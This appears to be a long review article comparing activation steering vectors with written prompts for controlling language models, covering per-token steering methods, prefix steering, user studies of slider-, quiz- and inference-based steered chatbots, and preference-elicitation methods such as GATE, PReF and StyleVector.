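A prompt can affect some tokens more than others, while an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount to each. For example, an instruction to write an email formally can strongly affect the choice between "Dear" and "Hi" but hardly affect the digits of a phone number, where there is no such choice to make. This is because each token draws on the instruction through attention, to a degree that depends on the token's own activation. A steering vector strong enough to change the greeting may also garble the phone number.

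### Where a prompt pushes

Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte measured this difference in *Steer Like the LLM* (May 2026). They have a model write a reply with a steering instruction in its prompt, then run that same reply through the model with and without the instruction. The difference is the instruction's effect on each token:

Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the instruction) − hᵢ (without it)

The length of Δ varies a great deal from token to token, whereas an ordinary steering vector has the same direction and length at every token. When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to be sycophantic, Δ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. It was consistently larger at sentence markers and at what Heyman and Vandeputte call branching points, where the reply could become more or less sycophantic. For example, if a user complains that traditional holidays have become too commercial, the reply reaches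 a branching point when it could go on either to praise the user or to discuss holidays.

The instruction's effect also varies across layers. In some layers it adds almost nothing, except at the first few tokens of the question. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, earlier researchers had chosen to steer at the last layer where the instruction added a lot, or at the layer just after. Steering works best there, perhaps because most of the instruction's effect is in place by then.

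### A coefficient for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte then built a control that imitates this pattern, called Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR). It has one steering vector v per layer, but it calculates a separate coefficient for each token from that token's activation:

h becomes h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · v

ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the push can switch off completely. Training might produce w = (1, 0, 1) and b = −1.5 for the earlier formality vector, (2, 0, −1). With α at 1, the activation (1, 1, 1) then gets a coefficient of 0.5, so the software adds (1, 0, −0.5). For (0, 1, 1), the sum is −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the software adds nothing. MAT-Steer's gates also vary by token, but they are trained to correct activations that look bad, while PSR is trained to copy a prompt's effect.

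For each personality trait, the model wrote 1,000 training replies under five different instructions. LLM judges scored them, and the researchers discarded any that were incoherent or lacked the trait. Training then adjusted v, w and b to match the steered activations as closely as possible to the prompted ones. Because PSR learns only from replies where the prompt worked, it can become more reliable than the prompt.

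The first test covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the methods at the strength where steered replies were as coherent as prompted ones. These are the average trait scores out of 100:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
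| Trained vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The averaged vectors did as well as prompts on personality in Bas and Novak's test, but they look far worse here because that test didn't compare the two methods at equal coherence.

Varying the steering strength by token clearly helps when steering a single layer. Steering every layer helps more, and using a separate coefficient for each token then makes little difference. Constant vectors trained to imitate a prompt at every layer beat the prompt on two of the three models. Applying the same strength to every token can therefore be only part of what is wrong with ordinary steering.

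Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements suggest why a uniform push can still work. At the steered layer, the push leaves the activations further from the prompted ones than they would be without steering. In later layers they move closer to the prompted ones, as the model redistributes the push into something like the uneven pattern of a prompt. PSR at every layer imitates the prompt very closely. For sycophancy on the smaller Llama, from about the tenth layer on, PSR matched the prompt's activations more closely than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did.

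Separate coefficients mattered much more in the second test, which used instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas. With a constant trained vector in one layer, four small models followed these instructions 11 to 19 percent of the time, hardly better than the 7 to 12 percent with no instruction. PSR in one layer raised this to 55 to 66 percent. A ban on commas matters only where a comma might come next, so a constant vector suits it poorly. Written instructions did better than PSR on three of the four models, scoring 62 to 86 percent across all four. Combining them with PSR gave 83 to 93 percent, though on one model the coherence score fell by 6 points on a 100-point scale.

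On the third test, AxBench, PSR at every layer scored 0.87 on Gemma-2-2B, against 0.73 for prompting. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 1.12 against 1.08. On the smaller model, PSR's replies expressed the concept more strongly than the prompted replies but were less relevant to the request (1.43 against 1.76 out of 2). The comparison somewhat favours PSR because it learned from replies written by a more capable model, while the prompted Gemma had to write its own.

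PSR's α could in principle work as a calibrated dial, because during training Heyman and Vandeputte set it to the judge's score for how strongly each reply showed the trait. They didn't test whether an α of 0.5 produces half as much of the trait as an α of 1.

### When one token can do the work of two

Zhu and Zhu (October 2026) approach the same question mathematically. They ask whether changing a token already in the prompt can have the same effect as adding a new one.

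As the model processes a token, attention gives each earlier token a weight, which sets how much to draw on it, and a value, which is what it contributes. The result is the weighted average of the values. Adding the word "formally" to a prompt adds another weighted value to that average. One can get the same result without the word by altering an existing token so that it has the combined weight of itself and "formally", and the weighted average of their values.

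Suppose each value is a single number. An existing token has weight 1 and value 2, the added word has weight 3 and value 6, and everything else has weight 4 and value 1. The average is (1 × 2 + 3 × 6 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 3. If we remove the added word and change the existing token's weight to 4 and its value to 5, the average is (4 × 5 + 4 × 1) / 8, which is also 3.

In symbols, the model calculates weights and values from activations using three tables of numbers, W_Q, W_K and W_V. If h is the activation of the token being processed and hⱼ that of an earlier token, then

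aⱼ = exp((W_Q h) · (W_K hⱼ) / √d)

output = Σⱼ aⱼ W_V hⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ

where aⱼ is the weight and d is the length of the list W_Q h. Call the existing token t and the added one p. Zhu and Zhu's first theorem gives a vector r to add to h_t:

r = [a_p / (a_t + a_p)] (h_p − h_t) + s z

The first part moves the existing activation towards that of the added word, three quarters of the way in the example, which gives the right value. The second part corrects the weight by adding an amount s of a direction z, which changes how much attention the token receives without changing what it contributes. The theorem requires that there is a z for which W_V z = 0 but (W_Q h) · (W_K z) isn't zero.

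This exact match holds for one attention head in one layer, with the rest of the context fixed. The vector r also depends on h, which changes with every new token. The same r still works if the change in h doesn't alter the relative weights that the match relies on. With one added word and one steered token, this rules out changes along at most two directions. Each additional prompt token or steered token can rule out another direction. If h moves outside the set of values for which r works, the error can grow in proportion to its distance from that set.

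Zhu and Zhu checked this with 100 examples on OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Errors tended to grow with the length of the prompt and the number of tokens steered. So adding the same vector to more tokens can make steering imitate a prompt less closely.

A real layer has many attention heads, and the same r has to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu construct a two-head case where each head has its own working r, but no single r works for both. Ordinary steering vectors also aren't computed from this formula. Zhu and Zhu call the ideal change "highly correlated" with a difference-in-means vector in their main text, but describe only a partial alignment in the appendix.

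Across a whole model, steering and prompting are probably not equivalent. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) presents evidence that two steering vectors put a model into states that no written prompt produces. Nobody can try every prompt, so the evidence comes from prompts filled with many examples and from an algorithm that works backwards from activations to text.

### Steering only at the start

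A prompt is in place before the reply begins, and the model can attend to it throughout the reply. Zhu and Zhu tried to steer the reply from its start in a similar way. Prefix Steering adds a difference-in-means vector at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes at the next four tokens, then stops. In one example, a user asks how to make a dangerous drug. With the vector added only at the last prompt token, the model writes "Sorry" and continues to refuse without further steering.

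Researchers tested Prefix Steering on four models, Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. They used five tasks: refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, ending a maths solution with the answer in a box, and ending one with the answer in plain text. For each method, they chose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80 percent of the model's unsteered score on a test of knowledge or maths. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of steering throughout, and lowered those scores less. Steering one token usually lowered them the least, but steering five gave stronger control.

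A single push may need to be stronger to replace many. Zhu and Zhu show that to match a coefficient λ at several tokens by steering only token j, the coefficient should be about

β = λ × (total attention weight of those tokens) / (attention weight of token j)

If one of two tokens has a quarter of their combined attention weight, steering it alone takes four times the coefficient needed when steering both. This equalizes only what attention passes on at one step, so the working strengths were still chosen by testing.

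Prompting did well on positive writing, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to put maths answers in boxes, which makes boxed answers easy to prompt for, but a prompt for plain text has to overcome that tendency. Their prompts were short, such as "Respond politely and respectfully", and a more emphatic prompt for plain text might have overcome it.

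The effect on answer format is surprising, because the model writes out its reasoning between the push and the answer. The push may have changed some lasting internal state, or it may have changed the first words, which then influenced the rest. The experiments don't show which. If the push worked through the first words, a brief push would suit refusals, where the first word largely determines whether the model refuses, better than a trait that has to last through a long chat.

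Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, went further and trained vectors specifically for this kind of use. Their vectors act on only four tokens, the first two and last two of the prompt. They compared these with trained vectors that act on every token, using AxBench concepts. While each method was bringing an unrelated concept into the replies, the models also had to solve school maths problems. These are the percentages they got right:

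| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Vector on every token | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Steering every token almost destroyed the models' ability to do maths, while steering four tokens preserved most of it. Prompting did the least harm. A weak steering vector for warmth would presumably do less damage.

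On AxBench's usual requests, the four-token vectors scored higher than prompts on the smaller Gemma (0.80 against 0.70) and slightly higher on Qwen (1.10 against 1.06), but lower on the larger Gemma (0.91 against 1.08). Their effect was weaker on the maths problems, where prompts ran to about 1,000 tokens. Their steering scores there were 0.39 and 0.58 on the two Gemma models, lower than those of the vectors that acted on every token. On Qwen they scored 1.08, higher than the every-token vectors but lower than prompting, which scored 1.47.

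Bao's blog post *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* (2026) gives an example of the damage from steering every token. When asked about the book *The Art of Thinking Clearly*, a small Gemma model steered towards references to video replied that the book "often incorporates various videos and graphics". With a vector applied only to the prompt, the model wrote that the book's content often serves as the basis for videos, which is possible.

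Bao also offers a reason why a fixed vector works well at the edges of a prompt. In a chat model, the first and last tokens are usually standard markers for the start and end of the user's turn. These are almost the same in every conversation, so a control that adapts to the activation has little to adapt to. When Bao trained an adaptive control and a fixed vector at those positions, the two learned nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.96. Later tokens can then draw on the altered markers through attention to varying degrees, as they would with an instruction.

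Bao and colleagues warn that vectors designed to be applied at every token can't simply be moved to the prompt, because the best directions differ between the two uses. Zhu and Zhu got good results from moving them, but they chose a new strength for each span, and their targets were broad ones like politeness, whereas many AxBench concepts are narrow. A developer who has a formality vector could try it at the last prompt token, which takes little effort, before training a new one.

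### What a better push still can't carry

Much of the gap between prompts and steering vectors comes from how researchers usually steer. They add an averaged vector at one layer, with the same strength at every token. Changing any of these choices can narrow the gap, and can close it for personality traits. But even when it is applied better, a single vector can't convey everything that a sentence can.

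Some instructions contain a detail that changes from one request to the next. "Include two sections" and "include three sections" are the same kind of instruction, but a single vector for "sections" can't specify the number. Five of the twelve types of format instruction that Heyman and Vandeputte tested need such a detail. When they left those out, PSR at every layer beat written instructions on three of the four models, including Phi-3-mini, where it scored 79 percent against 68. For some other instructions, training barely brought PSR's activations closer to the prompt's, which suggests that a prompt can change activations in ways that one direction per layer can't reproduce.

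A prompt can also supply facts that a steering vector lacks. If a prompt for Taylor's retirement toast mentions golf, the model can attend to that word where it is relevant, but a warmth vector contains nothing about Taylor. Applying the vector at better times wouldn't add this information, and it may not improve the vectors for public figures that did badly in Bas and Novak's test.

Bao found similar evidence in a small experiment. Llama-7B answered 38 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly before any training. Vectors on four prompt tokens, trained at every layer, raised this to 63 percent, and a LoRA adapter raised it to 68.9. Bao thinks the vectors taught the model the format of the answers but probably no new knowledge.

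A vector can be trained to hold exact text. Bao mentions an earlier experiment in which a single vector, used to set part of the activation to a fixed value, memorised up to 2,000 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. So the limit isn't simply the size of the vector. But each new passage would require training another vector, while a user could just paste the passage into the prompt.

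## Do people get what they want with less effort when they need not describe it?

People often find it easier to move a slider, compare two samples or answer a question than to describe what they want. It is less certain whether they also get better replies. The most direct evidence comes from Bo and colleagues, who built three chatbots on steering vectors and compared them with one that people could only prompt. The final version of their study appeared at a conference on user interfaces in November 2026.

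### Steering towards cheaper restaurants

Before involving any users, Bo and colleagues checked that vectors could change what a model recommends. They made vectors for five preferences, each with two ends: cost (budget or luxury), ambiance (touristy or hipster), age (kids or adults), time (evening or morning) and cuisine (Asian or American). GPT-4o wrote 50 to 80 sample replies for each end. The researchers trained linear probes to tell the two ends apart and used the probes' weights as vectors. These vectors steered all five models better than vectors made from averages or principal components did, although probes steered poorly on AxBench.

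The test questions were 30 real ones, such as "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?" To score a reply for cost, the researchers converted it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and compared it with the average embeddings of two sets of Yelp reviews:

effect = cos(reply, luxury reviews) − cos(reply, budget reviews)

Here cos is the cosine similarity. A reply with a similarity of 0.6 to the reviews of expensive places and 0.5 to the reviews of cheap ones scores 0.1.

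Strong steering can raise this score while ruining the text, so they also divided the change in score by the factor by which steering raised the text's perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model. If steering raises the score by 0.1 and doubles the perplexity, the corrected gain is 0.05.

Within each model's functional range, the corrected effect was nearly proportional to the coefficient. The range was about −10 to 10 for StableLM 2 1.6B and Qwen2.5-7B, and −30 to 30 for Mistral 7B and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Since 30 was the highest strength tested, the range may be wider for the last three models. When the researchers combined the age and cuisine vectors, the effects weakened only slightly at high strengths, but they had chosen that pair because it overlapped least.

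Next they added a preference to each question, such as "I am an early riser." This usually shifted the replies towards the stated preference, on top of the vector's effect. With the vector set to luxury and a prompt asking for cheap camping supplies, a model wrote that it would stay within budget and recommended a tent with a mesh canopy for stargazing. The size of the shift varied widely. Prompts had a large effect on time of day, but for cost they made a significant difference only on Gemma 2 9B. Bo and colleagues used that model for the user study because people could influence it by prompting as well as steering.

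### A slider, a quiz and a guess

Fourteen people from the United States and Canada each did four tasks, each with a different chatbot. They shopped for a gift, planned a vacation, looked for a restaurant and chose recipes for meals to prepare ahead. Each task tested one preference, such as cost for the gift. Before starting, people rated their preferences from 1 to 10. They then chatted until they were satisfied or five minutes had passed.

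With the baseline chatbot, PROMPT, people typed any preferences they wanted the model to consider. SELECT added a slider from −100 to 100, which they could move at any time.

CALIBRATE began with a short quiz. It showed two replies, A and B, written with different coefficients, and asked which was better. If the user slightly preferred B, the software moved A's coefficient halfway towards B's:

d_A becomes (d_A + d_B) / 2

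After two or three rounds, when the replies seemed about equally good, the software used the average of the two coefficients. Suppose a gift shopper starts with A at −60 and B at 60. She slightly prefers B, so A moves to 0. Then she slightly prefers A, so B moves to 30. The next two replies seem equally good to her, so the conversation begins at 15, a little on the luxury side. Because the coefficients can only move closer together, no later choice can bring the setting below 0, even if her first choice was a mistake.

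LEARN looked like an ordinary chatbot but changed the coefficient after each message:

d becomes d + p(dissatisfaction × direction)

A classifier estimates the probabilities that the message is negative and that it is neutral. Dissatisfaction is 0.75 times the negative probability plus 0.25 times the neutral one. The direction is +1 or −1, depending on whether the message is more similar to phrases like "I want more luxury" or "I want lower cost". The function p rescales the result to the model's functional range. For "I don't like these gifts, they're too expensive", the probabilities might be 0.8 for negative and 0.16 for neutral, giving a dissatisfaction of 0.64 and a push towards budget.

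The formula gives a completely neutral message, such as a question about opening hours, a dissatisfaction of 0.25, and the direction can't be zero. The setting therefore moves even when the user hasn't mentioned cost.

### Which chatbot matched people's preferences

Bo and colleagues again scored the chatbots' replies against Yelp reviews and compared the scores with the coefficients and with people's own ratings. They left out the first two turns for PROMPT and LEARN, which started with no information about the user. The first two columns of numbers are correlations, and the error is in points on the slider's scale.

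| Chatbot | Setting and output | Stated preference and output | Average error of the setting | Setting on the right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPT | no setting | 0.11 | no setting | no setting |
| SELECT | 0.54 | 0.46 | 27.8 | 86% |
| CALIBRATE | 0.04 | 0.59 | 41.4 | 86% |
| LEARN | 0.40 | 0.26 | 50.1 | 57% |

Replies from all three steered chatbots matched people's stated preferences better than PROMPT's did, although LEARN's correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. LEARN chose the correct side of the scale only slightly more often than chance. Even with SELECT, about one person in seven set the slider to the opposite side from their earlier rating. These people may have read the two scales differently or been shopping for someone with other tastes.

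CALIBRATE's results are the strangest, because its replies matched people's preferences best but had almost no relation to its steering strength. Bo and colleagues think the short quiz was often too coarse, and that people corrected its mistakes by prompting. For one participant who wanted an expensive gift, the quiz settled on −75, well toward the budget end of the scale, so the participant kept asking for "reputable or designer options" and the like. CALIBRATE's success therefore came at least partly from prompting, which did worst on its own. Comparing samples may have helped people work out what to ask for. With only 14 conversations, CALIBRATE's lead could also be chance.

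### How much the result can support

The sample is even smaller than the p-values suggest. A correlation of 0.46 among 14 people would have a p-value of about 0.1, but Bo and colleagues report one below 0.001, so they must have treated each reply as a separate data point. Replies from one conversation share the same user and stated preference, so they provide much weaker evidence than replies from different people. Finding a significant correlation for SELECT but not for PROMPT also doesn't establish that the two correlations differ.

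The slider also had a built-in advantage. People rated their preference for budget or luxury on a ten-point scale, and SELECT then gave them nearly the same scale. With PROMPT, they had to think of mentioning cost themselves. A slider is supposed to help with that, but a prompt-only chatbot could have helped just as much by asking "What's your budget?"

Scoring replies by their similarity to reviews may favour steering too. A luxury vector makes a model write about elegance and indulgence, much as reviews of expensive restaurants do. Someone who types "under $50" may get the list of suitable gifts they asked for, but the list would score badly if it didn't sound like a review of a cheap restaurant.

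Bo and colleagues warn that their baseline was weak because people got no template or other help with prompting. The model had 9 billion parameters, and larger models follow prompts much better. The results are reasonable evidence for putting a budget slider next to a small model's chat box, but little evidence about whether someone using a frontier model needs one.

### What people thought of the chatbots

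People didn't rate any of the three steered chatbots significantly higher than PROMPT for satisfaction, perceived control or likelihood of using it again. They did expect all three to remember their preferences better in future, but the study had only one session, so it didn't test this.

However, every participant's favourite, judged by how likely they were to use it again, was one of the steered chatbots. Six preferred SELECT, five LEARN and three CALIBRATE. If people had chosen among the four at random, there would have been only about a 2 percent chance that nobody picked PROMPT, though ties on a seven-point scale make that estimate rough. Participants were also more satisfied with their favourites than with PROMPT, but that comparison unfairly favours steering because it sets each person's best of three chatbots against a single baseline.

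Steering didn't clearly reduce typing either. Conversations averaged 5.3 turns with PROMPT, 6.0 with SELECT, 4.6 with CALIBRATE and 5.9 with LEARN, and the differences weren't significant. Messages were shortest with SELECT, averaging 49 characters against 59 for PROMPT, because people set their preferences with the slider. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 300 characters per conversation for both PROMPT and SELECT. CALIBRATE had the lowest total, about 250, but that excludes the quiz. Bo and colleagues didn't ask people how much effort any of the chatbots took.

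The interviews suggest why there was no overall winner. Some people wanted to be in control themselves, and one liked setting cost with the slider and doing everything else in conversation. Others preferred to type their thoughts and let LEARN infer the rest. One critic of LEARN felt judged by a chatbot that might assign them a preference they didn't have, and two other critics wanted to be able to edit what it had learned.

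Participants also disagreed about how long a setting should last. One compared PROMPT to talking to a stranger and liked being able to set preferences in advance with CALIBRATE. Another pointed out that people can change their minds within a conversation, and a third wanted to keep work and personal preferences separate. A coefficient that applies everywhere would suit the first participant but not the other two.

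LEARN displayed its current guess as a percentage, such as "40% budget". Two people found this helpful, one ignored it and one called it "judgy". The slider's numbers were also a problem for one participant, who doubted that the chatbot interpreted them the same way. That participant liked CALIBRATE's questions because they avoided "picking a word that you and the AI are defining differently". Another compared the questions to an eye test, where the patient only has to say whether A or B looks clearer. Showing sample replies at several slider positions might similarly help users understand the numbers.

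### Sliders that suggest the change

Mallavarapu and Gu asked about effort. Their software applies principal component analysis to the model's drafts and offers one to three sliders. Each slider has a label written by a second model and a short preview of the text at either end. Sixteen people used both this system and a prompt-only version that had the same model and showed changes between drafts in the same way.

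People reported lower mental demand, effort and frustration with the sliders, and felt about equally successful. They found the suggested dimensions useful, but 15 of the 16 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. The sliders evidently spared them some of the work of figuring out what they wanted. It is harder to say whether the writing improved, because the writers rated their own success.

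The software took about 9 seconds to find the dimensions. With the 15-second delay after each adjustment, a writer who tried four settings would wait another minute. Prompting involves waiting too, since first drafts took between 6 and 19 seconds. When the suggested sliders missed something, writers could create their own by naming a trait, but this took another 19 seconds and meant they again had to describe what they wanted.

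A slider can also help without a steering vector. Zhang and colleagues gave 12 people sliders and switches for phrases already in their prompts. Their texts came closer to the target preferences, and they felt more in control, than when they used prompting alone. Users still have to write "funny" or accept the software's suggestion of it, but they can set how funny the text should be without describing it.

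### Letting the model ask

Another approach keeps everything in words but has the model start the conversation. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict their decisions. They called this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They describe the aim as minimising a total cost:

α × (the user's time and mental effort) + β × (disagreement between the user and the model)

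The weights α and β depend on the task. Someone may accept a mediocre match to save two minutes when choosing a restaurant, but probably not when planning a wedding. Most steering benchmarks measure something like the second term and ignore the first. Li and colleagues held time roughly constant by giving everyone up to five minutes, and asked people how mentally demanding the process was.

The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. Some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. Others answered yes-or-no questions from GPT-4, answered its open-ended questions, or judged examples that GPT-4 made up, such as an article on yoga and mental health. On the article task, two further groups labelled examples from an existing collection. Everyone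 then made a new set of decisions, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that they would say yes to each. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if the person said no.

Yes-or-no questions produced better predictions than people's own paragraphs on all three subjects, though the difference on stealing bread could be due to chance. Across all the question types, GPT-4's questions did better than the paragraphs in 7 of 10 comparisons that also rewarded speed. People generally found the questions no more demanding than writing, and found yes-or-no questions and examples less demanding. Answering questions didn't seem to change their preferences, since they later made decisions similar to those of people who had only written a paragraph.

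People didn't notice at first that their paragraphs described their preferences incompletely. For articles, they rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7, then lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test examples. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's descriptions than with no information about those people.

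This evidence is stronger than Bo and colleagues' because it comes from far more people and measures both accuracy and effort. But each combination of method and subject had only 19 to 31 people, the model is from 2023, and the tasks involve predicting decisions rather than writing in someone's preferred style.

A model that asks questions still has to choose among dozens, as with the woman whose restaurant budget the chatbot didn't know. CAPE, the system in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), learns in advance from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then uses these links to pick informative questions for a new user and infer the preferences it didn't ask about. For example, if people who want quiet restaurants usually also want early bookings, a user's answer about noise also helps predict when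 they want to eat.

CAPE matched 80.8 percent of users' preferences on medical, maths, social and common-sense reasoning tasks, compared with 68.5 percent for a system trained by reinforcement learning. It also needed 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer interactions. Somebody must first collect complete profiles from earlier users, so part of the saving for a new user depends on those users' work.

### Choosing instead of answering

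Answering questions can be tiring too. In *Choice Vectors*, Watson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) first tried a long survey, which few people completed, and then a casual chat, which about 20 percent abandoned after a few exchanges. Li and colleagues paid their participants, who therefore had a reason to keep answering for five minutes.

Watson and colleagues settled on asking users to make about ten choices between two statements. One choice, for instance, is between opening an email with "Hey there!" and a joke, or with "Dear" and a name before sticking to key points. Each answer moves the user's profile a little along a known dimension, such as formality. In a pilot with 20 people, most finished within three minutes, and the researchers report that dropout fell by more than half compared with earlier versions.

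They also tested steering vectors, but made them from texts rather than from the ten choices. Several participants supplied two or three texts they liked and two or three they disliked, and the vector was the difference in activations between the two sets. About 70 to 85 percent of participants thought the vector brought the style of GPT-2 or LLaMA-7B closer to what they wanted. Those are small, old models, and a vector based on about five texts can easily capture the texts' subject as well as their style. The pilot therefore shows that people will complete a short quiz, but not that ten choices are enough to steer a model well.

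Watson and colleagues also estimate that formality and length account for about 80 percent of requests to regenerate a reply. If so, good controls for these two qualities would cover much of what people want changed, though not rarer requests such as answering without pronouns.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, have people choose between whole replies. Their method, PReF, assumes that most people's tastes are mixtures of a few shared factors. A user's score for reply y to request x is

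r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Each φ measures one factor, and each λ measures how much the user cares about it. The user prefers reply A to reply B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the same function as in preference training. Suppose the factors are formality and length, and a user who likes formal, short replies has weights of 1 and −0.5. Reply A scores 2 for formality and 3 for length, and reply B scores 1 and 0. Then r_A is 0.5 and r_B is 1, so the user should pick A about 38 percent of the time.

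A neural network learns the factors from many earlier users, so only the λs have to be found for a new user. After each answer, PReF picks the pair of replies whose outcome is most uncertain. In simulations, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. The software can then have a model write several replies and keep the one with the highest score for that user. This requires no access to activations, so it works with commercial models.

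In a test, 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons and then judged 15 pairs of replies without knowing that the purpose had changed. They preferred the personalised reply to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 57 to 77 percent).

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with people's own descriptions of how they wanted a model to behave. Replies based on those descriptions beat ordinary replies 61.9 percent of the time, while PReF's replies beat them 76.7 percent of the time after 5 comparisons and 80.2 percent after 10. However, language models stood in for the users, both supplying the preferences PReF learned from and judging the replies, which may favour PReF over a description written by the real person. The human volunteers didn't compare PReF with a prompt.

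Fifteen comparisons of two 150-word replies also require the user to read 4,500 words, which takes nearly 20 minutes at an ordinary pace. Many people could write decent custom instructions in that time. Five comparisons would take about six minutes.

### Using what someone has already written

The least demanding option for the user is a vector built from their own past writing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call theirs StyleVector in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*. For each text the user has written, such as a headline, a language model writes its own version for the same article. The two versions have the same subject but different styles, so the difference between their activations at the last token, averaged across all pairs, should capture mostly style.

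One writer's headlines often used a colon followed by tips for parents. For an article about the internet, Llama-2-7B wrote "Set boundaries and rules for internet use" without the vector and "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents" with it. The second headline is much closer to the writer's habits.

StyleVector was tested on six tasks, with an average of 18 to 287 past texts per person. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how much of the wording matches what the person actually wrote, in the same order:

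| Task | Past texts per person | No personalisation | Two past texts in the prompt | Adapter | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing tweets | 18 | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.283 |
| Product reviews | 34 | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.145 |
| Titles of papers | 90 | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.137 |
| Abstracts of papers | 120 | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
| News headlines | 287 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

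StyleVector came first or tied for first on every task, but the gain was tiny for abstracts and headlines, where people had supplied the most text. A large archive evidently doesn't guarantee a good vector. Preparing a vector took 12 to 27 seconds per person on the tasks with timings, compared with one or two minutes for an adapter. A stored vector took up about 1/1,700 as much space as an adapter.

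The prompts were again a weak baseline. The software chose the two past texts by subject rather than style, and nobody tried a written description of the person's habits. All 18 tweets would easily fit in a current model's prompt. Word overlap is also a poor measure of style, and no readers judged whether the results sounded like the person.

Past writing may not reveal how someone wants an assistant to write, either. A lawyer whose archive is full of contracts might still want chatty answers to questions about dinner. The StyleVector team acknowledge that one vector can blend habits from different settings, such as formal emails and casual posts. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a similar subtraction but clusters the examples and stores a vector for each cluster, which might keep the emails and the posts apart.

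### Where the effort goes

All of these methods remove some work, but most replace it with something else.

| Method | What the user no longer has to do | What the user does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Slider (SELECT) | Find words for the amount | Learn what the numbers mean, and check each new reply |
| Quiz before the chat (CALIBRATE) | Describe or set the preference | Compare two or three pairs, and correct a bad result by prompting |
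| Inference from messages (LEARN) | Set anything | Notice wrong guesses and argue against them |
| Suggested sliders (Mallavarapu and Gu) | Think of possible changes | Wait for new drafts, and test what the labels mean |
| Questions (GATE) | Decide what to mention | Answer for about five minutes |
| Comparing replies (PReF) | Describe the preference | Read 5 to 15 pairs |
| Past writing (StyleVector) | Describe or choose anything | Supply a few dozen texts or more, and fix what doesn't fit |

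Setting a preference once can save effort over many conversations. If a three-minute quiz saves ten seconds of typing per conversation, the user recovers the time after 18 conversations. For a single restaurant recommendation, typing "cheap" would be quicker. Most of these studies lasted one session, so they measured the effort of setting up a preference but not the effort saved later.

Wrong guesses can cancel out the effort users save by not describing what they want. The gift shopper whose quiz ended at −75 went through the calibration and also did the prompting it was supposed to replace.

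Little of the saved effort depends on a learned control. GATE puts users' answers into a prompt as plain text, PReF picks among finished replies, and Zhang and colleagues' sliders adjust word probabilities. A quiz like CALIBRATE's could just as well end by adding "prefers mid-priced gifts" to the user's custom instructions, where the user could read and change it. None of these studies used the same quiz answers to make both a vector and a written instruction, then tested which matched people's wishes better. Until one does, the evidence for sparing users from describing what they want mostly supports better ways of asking them.

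## What happens when a prompt and a learned control disagree, and who can tell?

A learned control in a product can conflict with the user's prompt. For example, a user may ask for formal replies from an assistant that the developer has steered towards casual ones. The result depends on how strong each influence is, and the user may not know that the learned control is there.

### How prompts and vectors add up

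A prompt and a steering vector can be measured on the same scale, according to Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They use "belief" for the probability that a model gives to one way of behaving. Steering shifts the starting belief, and examples in the prompt add evidence. In log-odds, the two effects simply add:

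log [p / (1 − p)] = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here p is the probability of the behaviour, and b is the baseline with no steering and no examples. The steering coefficient is m, and a measures how strongly this vector affects this model. N is the number of examples in the prompt, and γ sets how much they count. The exponent makes each additional example count less than the last (α is not the steering coefficient here).

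Assuming that models represent a trait so that its log-odds depend linearly on w · h, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation h, steering adds a constant to those log-odds. Adding mv to h raises them by m(w · v), whatever the text is about.

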